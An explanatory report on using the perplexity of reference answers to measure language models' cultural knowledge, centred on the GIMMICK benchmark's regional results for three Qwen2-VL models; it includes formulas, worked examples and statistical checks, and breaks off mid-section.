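# Perplexity of reference answers as a measure of a language model's cultural knowledge

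## What perplexity measures, and what counts as cultural knowledge

Answer perplexity is a measure of how much probability a language model assigns to the reference answer to a question. The reference answer, also called the ground-truth or gold answer, is the one treated as correct in a test. Instead of having the model generate an answer, a researcher places the reference answer after the question and calculates its perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the answer a higher probability. She takes a low perplexity as a sign that the model knows the fact. Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking*, applied the measure to questions about instruments, dances, festivals and crafts from around the world, each with a photograph attached.

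### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often pieces of words. A common word such as "guitar" may be a single token, while a rare name may be split into four or five. The model uses the context, which is everything before the next token, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", the model gives most of the probability to "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Picking the most probable token at every step is called greedy decoding.

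A language model can also score text that it did not write. A program feeds a given answer to the model one token at a time and, before each token, records the probability the model assigns to it.

A vision-language model also accepts images. An additional component converts the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes together with the question's tokens. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token. When Schneider and colleagues score an answer, they use the image and question as context and count only the answer's tokens towards the score.

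Perplexity combines the recorded probabilities into one number. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token in the answer a probability of 1, and there is no upper limit. Developers have long used perplexity to measure how well a model predicts long stretches of ordinary text. Answer perplexity covers only the few tokens of one answer and is averaged to account for the answer's length.

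Perplexity depends only on the probability of the reference answer, so a perplexity of 10 does not always mean that the model is undecided among ten equal choices. If the reference answer is a single token with a probability of 10%, its perplexity is 10 whether nine other tokens have 10% each or one wrong token has the remaining 90%. In the second case, the model strongly favors the wrong token.

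### How benchmarks test cultural knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for scoring answers. GIMMICK, a benchmark by Schneider and colleagues, draws on UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage and has questions in several formats.

In an open question, the model sees a picture and writes its own short answer. In one item, the picture shows a man with a long-necked lute from Azerbaijan, and the model must name the instrument; the reference answer is "Tar". In another, the model must give the title of a woman wearing a sash at a cherry festival in Morocco; the reference answer is "Cherry Queen". In multiple-choice items, the model chooses which of four countries or four regions a tradition comes from and only has to output a letter. For free description, the model writes a brief essay about a tradition, and a grader compares it with UNESCO's account.

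Multiple choice is the easiest format to score, but blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, and the options themselves can help the model recall the answer. Good wrong options are also hard to produce, because turning open questions into multiple-choice ones takes annotators with expert knowledge of the cultures concerned, whom Schneider and colleagues describe as hard to find or train. Open questions avoid these problems, but someone has to decide whether the model's wording amounts to the right answer.

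String matching is the easy way to decide whether a model's answer is correct. Schneider and colleagues use a version called relaxed accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's output begins with the reference answer. It is relaxed in that it ignores any text after the answer.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a woman plucking the metal tongues of a small wooden board with her thumbs. The question is which instrument she is playing, and the reference answer is "Mbira". The output "Mbira, a thumb piano from Zimbabwe" counts as correct because it begins with the reference answer. Three other outputs name the instrument but score zero: "Embira", which has one extra letter, "Sansi", which is a name for it in Malawi, and "She is playing an mbira", which has the name in the wrong place. "Harp", which is the wrong instrument, also scores zero. Read literally, the rule can accept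 a wrong answer: if the reference answer is "Tar", the output "Tarabuka", which is a drum, counts as correct because it begins with the same three letters.

A more lenient method is to have another language model grade the output against the reference answer, which gives a judge score. In GIMMICK the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the scale runs from 0 (completely wrong or irrelevant) through 50 (partially correct) to 100 (correct and complete). The choice of method can change which model looks better. On the open picture questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of October 2024, had a relaxed accuracy of 14% and an average judge score of 46, while the open-weight Qwen2-VL 72B had 15% and 35. Part of the difference comes from partial credit, which string matching never gives, and part probably comes from phrasing.

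Judging answers with a second model takes money and computing time, as Schneider and colleagues point out. It also makes the measurement depend on the second model's knowledge. If the reference answer is "Mbira" and the judge doesn't recognize the word "Sansi", it may well mark down a good answer. This is most likely with obscure local terms, which are the ones the judge was brought in to handle.

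### Why score the reference answer instead

Researchers were using a model's probabilities to measure its knowledge before today's chat models existed. In September 2019, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced a test called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They rewrote facts as sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and had models rank about 21,000 candidate words to fill it. BERT, a Google model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, performed best.

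For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, second. Scoring only the top answer would count this as a failure, even though the two probabilities were almost identical, at about one in six each. Across a large set of facts from Wikidata, BERT's larger version ranked the right word first about 32% of the time, and BERT ranked it in the top ten about 60% of the time.

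LAMA's limits explain some of what came later. It accepted only single-token answers, because Petroni and colleagues thought that the extra settings needed to generate longer ones would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. This rule would almost certainly have excluded Fichee-Chambalaalla, a festival that is a reference answer in GIMMICK. Petroni and colleagues also noticed that rewording a sentence could improve or worsen the results, and concluded that the test measured a lower bound on what a model knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, calls LAMA one of the earliest and most widely used tests of its type, and reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or negations to the sentences. BERT could also guess some answers from superficial cues in the words, so the test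 could overestimate its knowledge as well as underestimate it.

There is also evidence of partial knowledge in newer models. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. On questions from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, the top-ranked token from Meta's LLaMA3-8B matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of the top five matched 57.9% of the time. The second figure probably overstates the model's knowledge, because Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive letters with the correct answer, so "the" matches "Netherlands".

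Another experiment by Tao and colleagues does not depend on the size of the list. Their instructions allowed the models to reply "unsure". When they blocked that reply, the larger LLaMA3-70B went from 11.2% to 23.0% correct on the best-known DBpedia subjects. Blocking the reply added no information, so the model could already answer some of the questions to which it had replied "unsure".

Scoring the reference answer can detect knowledge that the generated answer misses. If "Mbira" is the model's second choice by a narrow margin, its perplexity will be low even though the generated answer is wrong. This method needs no judge or string-matching rule because there is no output to grade.

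Perplexity is also continuous, which matters most for weak models. Accuracy records a zero whether the model gave the correct answer a probability of one in five or one in five million. If a small model gets fewer than one open question in ten right, an accuracy comparison between world regions rests on a few dozen correct answers in each. Perplexity gives a number for every question, but it is difficult to establish whether those numbers are steady enough to support a ranking of regions.

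One drawback is that the researcher needs access to the probabilities the model assigns to a chosen text, which is straightforward with downloadable models and often impossible with commercial ones. Spelling and local names also remain a problem, because the researcher has to choose which form to use in the reference answer. A model that assigns a higher probability to "Sansi" may assign a low one to "Mbira", and the perplexity of "Mbira" will then be high for a reason that has little to do with whether the model has learned about the instrument.

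### What it means for a model to know something

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) observe in *Inside-Out* that researchers have no settled definition of knowledge for language models. Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it predicted the missing word in a sentence stating that fact. Gekhman and colleagues object to any test that relies on one generated answer, since the output can change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens. They propose instead to collect correct and plausible incorrect answers to a question, score them all, and measure knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They define full knowledge as the correct answer scoring higher in every pair.

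The rest of this report uses a simpler working definition, in which a model knows a fact if it can supply that fact from its trained weights when suitably asked. This is called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or weights. It excludes facts that the model has just read in its context. The definition includes "suitably asked" because one phrasing of a question may fail where another succeeds.

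Answer perplexity is fallible evidence of knowledge in this sense. For example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is "Volvo Buses", but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. One of their scores is an answer's length-adjusted probability, which is one divided by its perplexity. Converted to perplexity, their figures are about 1.1 for the wrong answer "BMW", about 9 for the acceptable answer "Volvo", and roughly 1,000 for "Volvo Buses". These perplexities suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, but a simple classifier they had trained to detect correct answers from the model's internal activity ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

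Gekhman and colleagues found more cases like this when they tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Whether such a model "knows" the answer depends on the definition. Under the working definition it does not, or at least nobody has yet found a suitable way of asking. Either way, high perplexity is weak evidence that the information is missing from the weights.

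The word "cultural" needs a similar restriction. Schneider and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 papers on culture in language models, none of which defined culture. Benchmarks use stand-ins for it, most often countries and regions. GIMMICK assigns each tradition to one or more of 144 countries and groups those countries into UNESCO's six regions, which place Türkiye in Western Europe and North America, and Uzbekistan in Eastern Europe. Borders fit some traditions badly. For example, the engraving of gold, silver and copper is a single entry shared by ten Arab countries.

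*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 benchmarks and objects to treating countries as cultures and culture as a set of fixed facts, where anthropologists see something that people practise, change and argue about. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticises a "trivia-centered paradigm" but grants that knowing cultural facts is important. This leaves room for a test of recall, provided that nobody reads it as a test of whether a model can behave well among the people concerned. The paper's criticism of accuracy and similar metrics is a bigger problem for answer perplexity. Those metrics assume one correct answer and so penalise legitimate variation, and answer perplexity makes the same assumption more strictly because it scores one particular string of tokens.

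## Scoring a reference answer step by step

Computing answer perplexity takes a few lines of code. Most of the choices that can change the result concern what to include in the context and how to combine the scores from many questions into one figure.

### Running the model over a finished answer

In an invented example, a photograph shows a man playing a kora, a West African harp with a gourd body. The question asks for the name of the instrument, and the reference answer is "Kora". The program first assembles the context from the image, the question and any instructions or hints. For a chat model, it usually adds the chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Without those markers, the answer would look like a continuation of the user's message, and its probability could be quite different.

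The program then appends "Kora" as though the model had written it. In this example, the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the word into "K" and "ora".

A single run of the model is enough to score both tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute a next-token distribution at every position of the input, using only the tokens up to that position. Scoring a finished text can use all these distributions at once, whereas generating text requires only the last one. Each token's probability comes from the position before it, so the probability of "K" comes from the last position of the context and the probability of "ora" comes from the position of "K".

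The model receives "K" as input whether or not it would have generated that token itself, a method called teacher forcing. Suppose "K" has a probability of 0.2 and "ora", given "K", has a probability of 0.9. The 0.9 means only that "ora" is likely after "K". If the model had generated its own answer, it might have started with "Harp".

The run also produces predictions for the question tokens, which the program has to leave out of the score. This is called answer masking. In PyTorch, a widely used programming library, the usual method is to label every question token −100, which the loss function skips by default. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, the same quantity that training reduces. The question tokens still influence the score because the model uses them to predict the answer.

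Without the mask, the perplexity would include the question tokens, which would hide most of the differences between answers. Suppose the question has 18 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. The perplexity over these and the two answer tokens would be 2.03, compared with 2.36 over the answer tokens alone. If the probability of "K" fell from 0.2 to 0.001, making the model very unlikely to produce the reference answer, the unmasked perplexity would rise only to 2.65, while the masked perplexity would rise to 33.

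### From token probabilities to perplexity

The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, here 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Products are awkward to compare, because every additional token makes them smaller, and a computer may round a very small one to zero. The program therefore takes the logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign, averages over the answer's tokens, and exponentiates the average to undo the logarithm. For a context x and an answer y with the N tokens y₁ to y_N, the standard formula is:

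PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ), summed over t = 1, …, N

The logarithm is the natural one. For "Kora" the calculation looks like this:

| Answer token | What the model has seen | Probability | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | context | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| ora | context and "K" | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Whole answer | | 0.18 | 1.715 |

Dividing 1.715 by two tokens gives 0.857, and the exponential of 0.857 is the perplexity, 2.36. Taking the square root of 0.18, which is 0.42, and dividing one by it gives the same number. Two tokens with a probability of 0.42 each would have produced the same perplexity, so the score does not show that nearly all the difficulty in this answer was in the first token.

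Schneider and colleagues give a slightly different formula for GIMMICK. Their sum starts at t = 0, which gives N + 1 terms for N tokens, and each token's probability depends only on the context and yₜ₋₁. If the formula is read literally, the model predicts the last piece of "Fichee-Chambalaalla" from the image, the question and only the piece immediately before it. A transformer normally uses all the earlier pieces, and making it do otherwise would take extra work. Both differences are probably notation errors, so the standard formula is the sensible reading.

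The score also depends on whether the program counts the marker that ends the model's reply. Schneider and colleagues define y as the tokens of the ground-truth answer, which suggests that they leave the marker out. If so, the score covers every reply that starts with those tokens. As with relaxed accuracy, "Tar" can then get credit for "Tarabuka" if the tokenizer splits the longer word after its first three letters. Counting the marker would remove this leniency, but it can lower the perplexity even though it makes the full reply less probable. If the marker after "Kora" had a probability of 0.5, the probability of the full reply would halve to 0.09, but the perplexity would fall from 2.36 to 2.23 because the program would average over three tokens instead of two.

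### Bits per byte

The number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer, and different model families have different tokenizers. One remedy is to divide by the answer's length in bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the bits per byte of a correct answer as its negative log-likelihood divided by the number of bytes it occupies in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. With B for that number of bytes, and logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits, the formula is:

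BPB(y | x) = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, N

"Kora" has a probability of 0.18, which corresponds to 2.47 bits, and occupies four bytes, so its score is 0.62 bits per byte. If another model kept "Kora" as a single token and gave it the same probability, the perplexity would be 5.56 instead of 2.36, but the bits per byte would still be 0.62.

In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) calls bits per byte "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity" and uses it to compare models that differ only in their tokenizers. The unit is tokenizer-agnostic, but changing the tokenizer can still change the probabilities a model learns, and therefore its score in bits per byte.

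Measuring length in bytes also introduces a bias. Meister points out that a Latin letter takes one byte and a Chinese character three or four. The total bits for an answer in Chinese characters are therefore divided by more bytes, which makes comparisons between scripts uneven. The effect would be small for GIMMICK, whose questions and answers are in English, but not quite zero, because accented letters take two bytes. For example, "Pohã Ñana", the name of a Guaraní tradition of medicinal herbs, has nine characters, counting the space, and eleven bytes.

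A program that has the token probabilities can report both measures without running the model again. Readers need the length of each answer in tokens and in bytes to convert one measure into the other, so they can't do so from a regional average of perplexity alone.

### Combining the scores of many questions

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions, and a comparison of world regions needs one figure for each region. Suppose a region has three questions, with perplexities of 5, 10 and 2,000. Four reasonable rules give very different results:

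| Rule | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 + 10 + 2,000, divided by 3 | 672 |
| Pooled tokens | Average over all tokens, if the answers have 1, 1 and 4 tokens | 305 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 5 × 10 × 2,000 | 46 |
| Median | Middle value | 10 |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the hardest question, which supplies 99% of the sum. The geometric mean is found by averaging the three answers' mean negative log-likelihoods and then exponentiating, so doubling one answer's perplexity multiplies the result by the same factor whether the change is from 5 to 10 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Pooling treats all the answers as one long text, so longer answers get more weight, which in this example favors the hardest one.

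The choice of mean can also reverse a ranking. If a second region had three questions with a perplexity of 60 each, it would look far better known than the first by the arithmetic mean (60 against 672) but less well known by the geometric mean (60 against 46). The geometric mean is the better default for describing typical questions, because it averages logarithms, as the calculation of each perplexity does. A researcher who cares most about complete failures might have reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. Readers need to know which mean was used to interpret a regional perplexity.

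Schneider and colleagues explain how they compute the perplexity of each question in GIMMICK, but not how they combine these perplexities into a figure for each region. Of the 2,233 picture questions, 63 belong to more than one region because they concern traditions that cross regional borders. Schneider and colleagues do not mention whether these questions count toward the average of every region they belong to. The effect is probably small, unless the averages are arithmetic means and one of the 63 questions has an enormous perplexity.

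### The GIMMICK and ElephantBench recipes

Schneider and colleagues print their prompt template, which has a place for the question and, on the next line, a place for hints. One hint names the region or regions a tradition comes from, and another names the country or countries. A prompt can include either hint, both or neither, and they tested all four versions when they measured accuracy. For perplexity, they say only that it is conditioned on the input context, so it is unclear whether that context included a hint. If a hint named Azerbaijan, a low perplexity for "Tar" is evidence that the model can connect the picture with an instrument from a given country, which takes less knowledge than recognizing the instrument unaided. A prompt without hints is the best guess because it is the simplest version of the task. They also don't say whether the program applied the models' chat template.

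The formula assumes that the answer directly follows the prompt, which puts a chat model at a disadvantage if it tends to answer in sentences. A model that always names the kora correctly but opens 80% of its replies with "The instrument is" can give the bare answer "Kora" a probability of at most 0.2, because "The" takes up the other 0.8. The first-token probability of 0.2 in the worked example could therefore come from a model that divides its probability among several instruments, or from one that reliably names the kora but usually does so in a full sentence.

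Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, use a scoring method that avoids most of this problem. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 text-only questions about little-known facts on which published sources disagree, and each question has at least two accepted answers. For example, sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26 or August 27, 1910. To score a model, they put the accepted answers into a short, natural reply, apply the model's own chat template and turn off its reasoning mode. The whole reply serves as context, but the question and the connecting words are masked, so the loss covers only the answer tokens.

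In the kora example, this would mean giving the model the reply "The instrument is a kora" and scoring only "kora". The sentence fixes the format of the answer, so the probability of the name depends more on knowledge and less on style. However, the masked words can reveal information about the answer. The article "a" makes "kora" more likely and "oud", which would need "an", less likely. An evaluator can reduce such leaks by choosing a neutral sentence, such as one that ends in a colon before the name, although any sentence still adds context that can affect the probability.

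ElephantBench's paired answers add another complication because the two dates of birth differ only in the day. The first date is already in the model's context when it predicts the second, so it can easily predict the month and year by copying them. The program averages over the tokens of both answers, so the copied tokens lower the perplexity without being evidence that the model has knowledge of a second account. A benchmark with one reference answer per question, like GIMMICK, avoids this problem.

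To compare perplexity with the quality of generated answers, Pan and colleagues group the questions by how well the model answered them and report the geometric mean perplexity for each group. They find that better answers tend to go with lower perplexities, and propose the measure as a substitute for generating and grading answers that takes much less computation. In their main evaluation, a model could produce up to 32,768 tokens per question, including reasoning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then graded each response. Scoring the accepted answers instead takes one run over a short text.

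The two recipes would give different perplexities for the same model and fact. If one model scores 20 with one recipe and another model scores 8 with the other, we can't tell which model knows more. Even within one recipe, models can be compared only if they are scored with the same template and averaging rule.

### Closed models and models that reason

Perplexity can't be computed for many closed models because it requires token probabilities. Many of these models' interfaces return only the generated text. Some also return the probabilities of the generated tokens, perhaps with a few alternatives at each step. That is enough to score "Kora" if the model happens to write it, but usually not if it writes "Harp", because the model never computed the probability of "ora" after "K".

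In GIMMICK, Schneider and colleagues tested 20 vision-language models, five of them proprietary, on the picture questions, but calculated perplexities only for the three sizes of the open-weight Qwen2-VL. They therefore reported none for GPT-4o, which had the highest relaxed accuracy.

An evaluator can estimate the probability of an answer from a closed model by asking the same question many times, with random sampling on, and counting how often the answer appears. If "Kora" has a probability of 0.18, a hundred replies will contain it about 18 times, give or take four. This works for answers the model gives fairly often. An answer with a probability of one in five million will almost certainly not appear in a hundred replies or even a thousand, so counting can't distinguish it from one that is ten times likelier. Counting also brings back the problem of deciding which replies are correct.

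The other practical limit is that answer perplexity, in both recipes, measures how likely the reference answer is as an immediate reply, with no chain of reasoning written out first. That suits the Qwen2-VL models, which have no separate reasoning stage, but many models of 2026 have one and are normally used with it on. Pan and colleagues measured the share of questions on which a model gave all the accepted answers. Reasoning raised this share by about 13 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and lowered it by 0.6 points for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 2 billion parameters. Perplexities measured with reasoning off can therefore underrate some models more than others.

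Scoring the answer after the reasoning is possible in principle, but it loses much of the measure's appeal. The probability of "Kora" would depend on the chain of reasoning before it, so the evaluator would have to generate many chains and average the probabilities over them, which takes roughly as much compute as generating answers in the ordinary way. The probability would also tend to be close to one after a chain that identifies the instrument as a kora and close to zero after one that identifies it as a harp, so the average over ten chains would be little more than the fraction that reached the right answer.

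## The GIMMICK study: six world regions and three model sizes

Schneider and colleagues at the University of Hamburg published GIMMICK in July 2025. They tested 31 models on six tasks. The perplexity test is a small part of the study. It covers three models and one task, and the paper reports it in a few sentences, a formula and a bar chart. The rest of the paper helps in interpreting the perplexities because it describes where the questions came from and how well the same three models answered them.

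### How GPT-4o and 18 volunteers produced the questions

Schneider and colleagues used 728 heritage records from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency. Each record has a title, an English description, a list of countries, several photographs and at least one video. Coverage is uneven, with 226 records for 35 countries in Asia and the Pacific and 73 for 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

GIMMICK produced its picture questions by giving GPT-4o one photograph at a time, together with the record it came from, and asking for questions that nobody could answer from the picture alone or from cultural knowledge alone. GPT-4o could take the answers from UNESCO's description, so it didn't need to know them. It wrote 17,369 question–answer pairs. A program then removed questions with words such as "maybe" or "could", answers too abstract to appear in a photograph, and answers that did not occur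 word for word in the description. The reference answers in the remaining 9,900 pairs are therefore all in UNESCO's English wording.

Eighteen volunteers checked 4,114 of these pairs in a first round, one person per pair, against seven requirements for the question and four for the answer. About 69% passed. Five of the volunteers then did a second round for pay, and Schneider and colleagues kept only the pairs that both annotators had approved. This left 2,233 questions about 1,928 photographs.

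The volunteers had spent most of their lives in ten countries, which together cover all six regions, but some regions had very few volunteers. Five were from Germany and eight from Asian countries, but only one each came from Ethiopia, Egypt, Guatemala and Russia. The five people in the second round came from Iran, Egypt and Germany, so the final check included nobody from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America or Eastern Europe.

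Coverage also varies widely between countries in the same region. In the first round, 84 pairs concerned Croatia and 69 Azerbaijan, but only 5 concerned Russia. "Eastern Europe" in GIMMICK is therefore a particular selection of traditions. Schneider and colleagues warn that there are too few questions to judge individual countries.

GPT-4o wrote the study's questions, was tested on them and graded the answers for the judge score. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased toward Western contexts, and they relied on UNESCO's descriptions and the annotators to reduce the effect of this bias. The perplexity test didn't use GPT-4o's answers or grades. But GPT-4o may have written clearer questions about the traditions it was most accurate about, which would make those questions easier for other models too.

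### Regional gaps in accuracy

All 20 vision-language models had their highest relaxed accuracy on questions about Western Europe and North America ("the West"), and 19 had their lowest on questions about sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o, the best model overall, got 25% of the picture questions right, with 32% for the West and 17% for sub-Saharan Africa. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the percentages don't show what current models know.

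The mix of topics does not explain why the five commercial models' accuracy on all the questions was 25% for the West but 13% for sub-Saharan Africa. The models did average 30% on food and 28% on instruments, but only 10% on festivals and 8% on rituals. Sub-Saharan Africa has more questions than the West about rituals (73 against 18), but it also has more about instruments (64 against 14), one of the easier topics. If the models had done equally well on a topic whatever the region, their accuracy on the ten most common topics would have been about 16% for sub-Saharan Africa and 15% for the West.

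The type of task matters more. When the models had to choose a tradition's region of origin from four options, the ranking of regions was mostly reversed, and the West scored below the other five. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this is because non-Western traditions have more distinctive visual and linguistic features. A model may be able to place a festival in Africa but not name it. The perplexity test used the open picture questions, so its results concern more specific knowledge, such as a festival's name.

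### The perplexity results

Schneider and colleagues first added the judge score to allow for misspelled and alternative names. It was higher than relaxed accuracy but showed the same bias toward the West. They then added answer perplexity as a "more fine-grained" measure of the models' knowledge of the concepts.

GIMMICK computes the perplexity of reference answers for Qwen2-VL, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, at its three sizes of 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters (2B, 7B and 72B). The paper doesn't explain this choice, but one advantage is that the three models share a tokenizer, so each reference answer has the same number of tokens in all of them.

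The table compares the perplexity findings with relaxed accuracy, in percent, on prompts without hints. "High" and "low" are relative to the other regions for the same model.

| Region | Questions | 2B accuracy | 7B accuracy | 72B accuracy | 2B perplexity | 7B and 72B perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 285 | 13.33 | 17.19 | 22.46 | Below the top two | Low |
| Eastern Europe | 347 | 8.36 | 10.95 | 21.04 | One of the two highest | Low |
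| Asia and the Pacific | 475 | 9.68 | 9.47 | 17.47 | Below the top two | Low |
| Arab states | 393 | 6.11 | 8.91 | 13.99 | Below the top two | High |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 423 | 7.33 | 9.69 | 13.00 | Below the top two | Not stated |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 397 | 4.03 | 5.79 | 8.31 | One of the two highest | High |

The question counts add up to more than 2,233 because they include each of the 63 cross-regional questions once for every region it belongs to. The accuracy percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers only if the questions are counted this way. For example, the West's 13.33% is 38 out of 285. The perplexity averages probably include the cross-regional questions in the same way.

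For the 7B and 72B models, perplexity was lower for the West, Eastern Europe, and Asia and the Pacific than for the Arab states and sub-Saharan Africa. Schneider and colleagues conclude that this fits the accuracy results. For the 2B model, Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa had the highest perplexity. Sub-Saharan Africa also had the lowest accuracy, but Eastern Europe had the third highest.

The perplexity columns contain words instead of numbers because the study reports regional perplexities only in a bar chart, with an axis from 0 to 600. This range suggests that at least one regional average was in the hundreds. Geometric means that large would be surprising, since the later pieces of a name are usually easy to predict once the first is known, so the averages are easier to explain as arithmetic means.

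### How firm the agreement is

For the two larger models, the agreement is between two groups of regions. This is looser than a match between full rankings, because the text does not give the order within each group and leaves out Latin America. If the five regions it mentions were ordered at random, the Arab states and sub-Saharan Africa would take the last two places one time in ten. The 7B and 72B models also answered the same questions and probably learned from similar data, so the second model adds less evidence than an independent test would.

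Chance affects the accuracies too. An accuracy p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far it would typically move with a different sample of similar questions. For the gap between two regions, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. A gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be noise. Some of the most relevant gaps are:

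| Model | Regions compared | Gap in accuracy (points) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 72B | Asia and the Pacific over sub-Saharan Africa | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 72B | Asia and the Pacific over Arab states | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 7B | Asia and the Pacific over sub-Saharan Africa | 3.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 7B | Asia and the Pacific over Arab states | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
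| 2B | Eastern Europe over sub-Saharan Africa | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 2B | Eastern Europe over Arab states | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 2B | Asia and the Pacific over Eastern Europe | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The perplexity grouping is weakest at the boundary between Asia and the Pacific (low perplexity) and the Arab states (high perplexity). For the 7B model, the two regions have nearly the same accuracy, and the Arab states have a slightly higher judge score (28.72 versus 28.19) despite their higher perplexity. The 72B model's judge scores do separate the regions, with 32.77 for the Arab states and 38.65 for Asia and the Pacific.

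Each group taken as a whole is much easier to tell apart from the other. The 7B model answered 12% of the questions correctly in the three low-perplexity regions and 7% in the two high-perplexity ones, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. The 72B model answered 20% and 11% correctly, a gap of about 5.3 standard errors. Accuracy therefore supports the broad division in the perplexities, though it cannot confirm every region's place.

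These calculations treat every question as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are. Many questions concern the same heritage record, and a model trained on no text about a festival will probably miss every question about it. The 397 questions about sub-Saharan Africa come from at most 73 records, an average of more than five each, while Eastern Europe's 347 come from at most 150. If the results of questions on the same record had a correlation of 0.2, the 2B model's gap between Eastern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa would fall from 2.4 standard errors to about 2.0. The 0.2 is a guess, but any positive correlation would make the gap smaller relative to its standard error.

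### Eastern Europe and the 2B model

Eastern Europe ranks third in the 2B model's accuracy, but that rank is uncertain. The model answered 29 of the 347 questions about the region correctly, and the differences from Asia and the Pacific, which ranks higher, and from Latin America and the Arab states, which rank lower, could all be noise. The lead over sub-Saharan Africa is better supported, but accuracy on the picture questions alone doesn't rule out that Eastern Europe belongs near the bottom.

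Two other results from the study make this less likely. One is the judge score. The other is relaxed accuracy on a video task, for which Schneider and colleagues reused the picture questions, replacing the word "image" with "video" and the photograph with a ten-second clip. The 2B model's results on all three measures, without hints, were:

| Region | Picture accuracy (%) | Picture judge score (0–100) | Video accuracy (%) |
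| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West | 13.3 | 28.9 | 19.7 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9.7 | 25.2 | 13.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 8.4 | 25.1 | 16.7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.3 | 23.9 | 15.7 |
| Arab states | 6.1 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.0 | 21.0 | 6.7 |

Eastern Europe comes third by judge score, almost level with Asia and the Pacific. It comes second on the videos, ten points (3.8 standard errors) ahead of sub-Saharan Africa. The three measures share most of their questions, so they are not independent, but none of them puts Eastern Europe near the bottom, where perplexity puts it.

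Schneider and colleagues attribute the unusual perplexities to "the overall brittleness of the model", but they do not test this explanation. Brittleness usually means that a model's scores change greatly with small changes in the prompt, the wording or the sample of questions. Brittleness is plausible in such a small model, but it does not explain why Eastern Europe stands out, or why the model's accuracy varies by region in much the same way as that of the larger models. In the three regions where the larger models had low perplexity, the 2B model got 10% of the questions right, compared with 5% in the Arab states and sub-Saharan Africa.

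The accuracy and the perplexity can both be correct because they depend on different questions. Eastern Europe's accuracy comes from the 29 questions the model got right. Its average perplexity depends mostly on the other 318, where the reference answer may have been the model's second choice or one it gave almost no probability. The model could be about as accurate in Eastern Europe as in Asia and the Pacific, but give much lower probability to the reference answers on the questions it misses.

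A handful of answers could also be responsible. If the regional figures are arithmetic means, five one-token answers with a probability of one in 30,000 each would add about 430 to Eastern Europe's average, most of the chart's height. An odd spelling or an unlucky question could make an answer that improbable. The median perplexity for each region would show whether this happened.

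## How perplexity relates to answering correctly

Eastern Europe ranked third of six regions by the 2B model's accuracy but near the bottom by perplexity. The two rankings can differ because an answer's perplexity doesn't always determine whether the model gives that answer. If the perplexity is below a certain threshold, the model is sure to give the answer. Otherwise, the outcome depends on how much probability the model assigns to other answers, which perplexity doesn't measure.

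### A perplexity low enough to guarantee the answer

Perplexity can be converted back into the probability of the whole answer. For an answer y with N tokens in a context x:

p(y | x) = PPL(y | x)^(−N)

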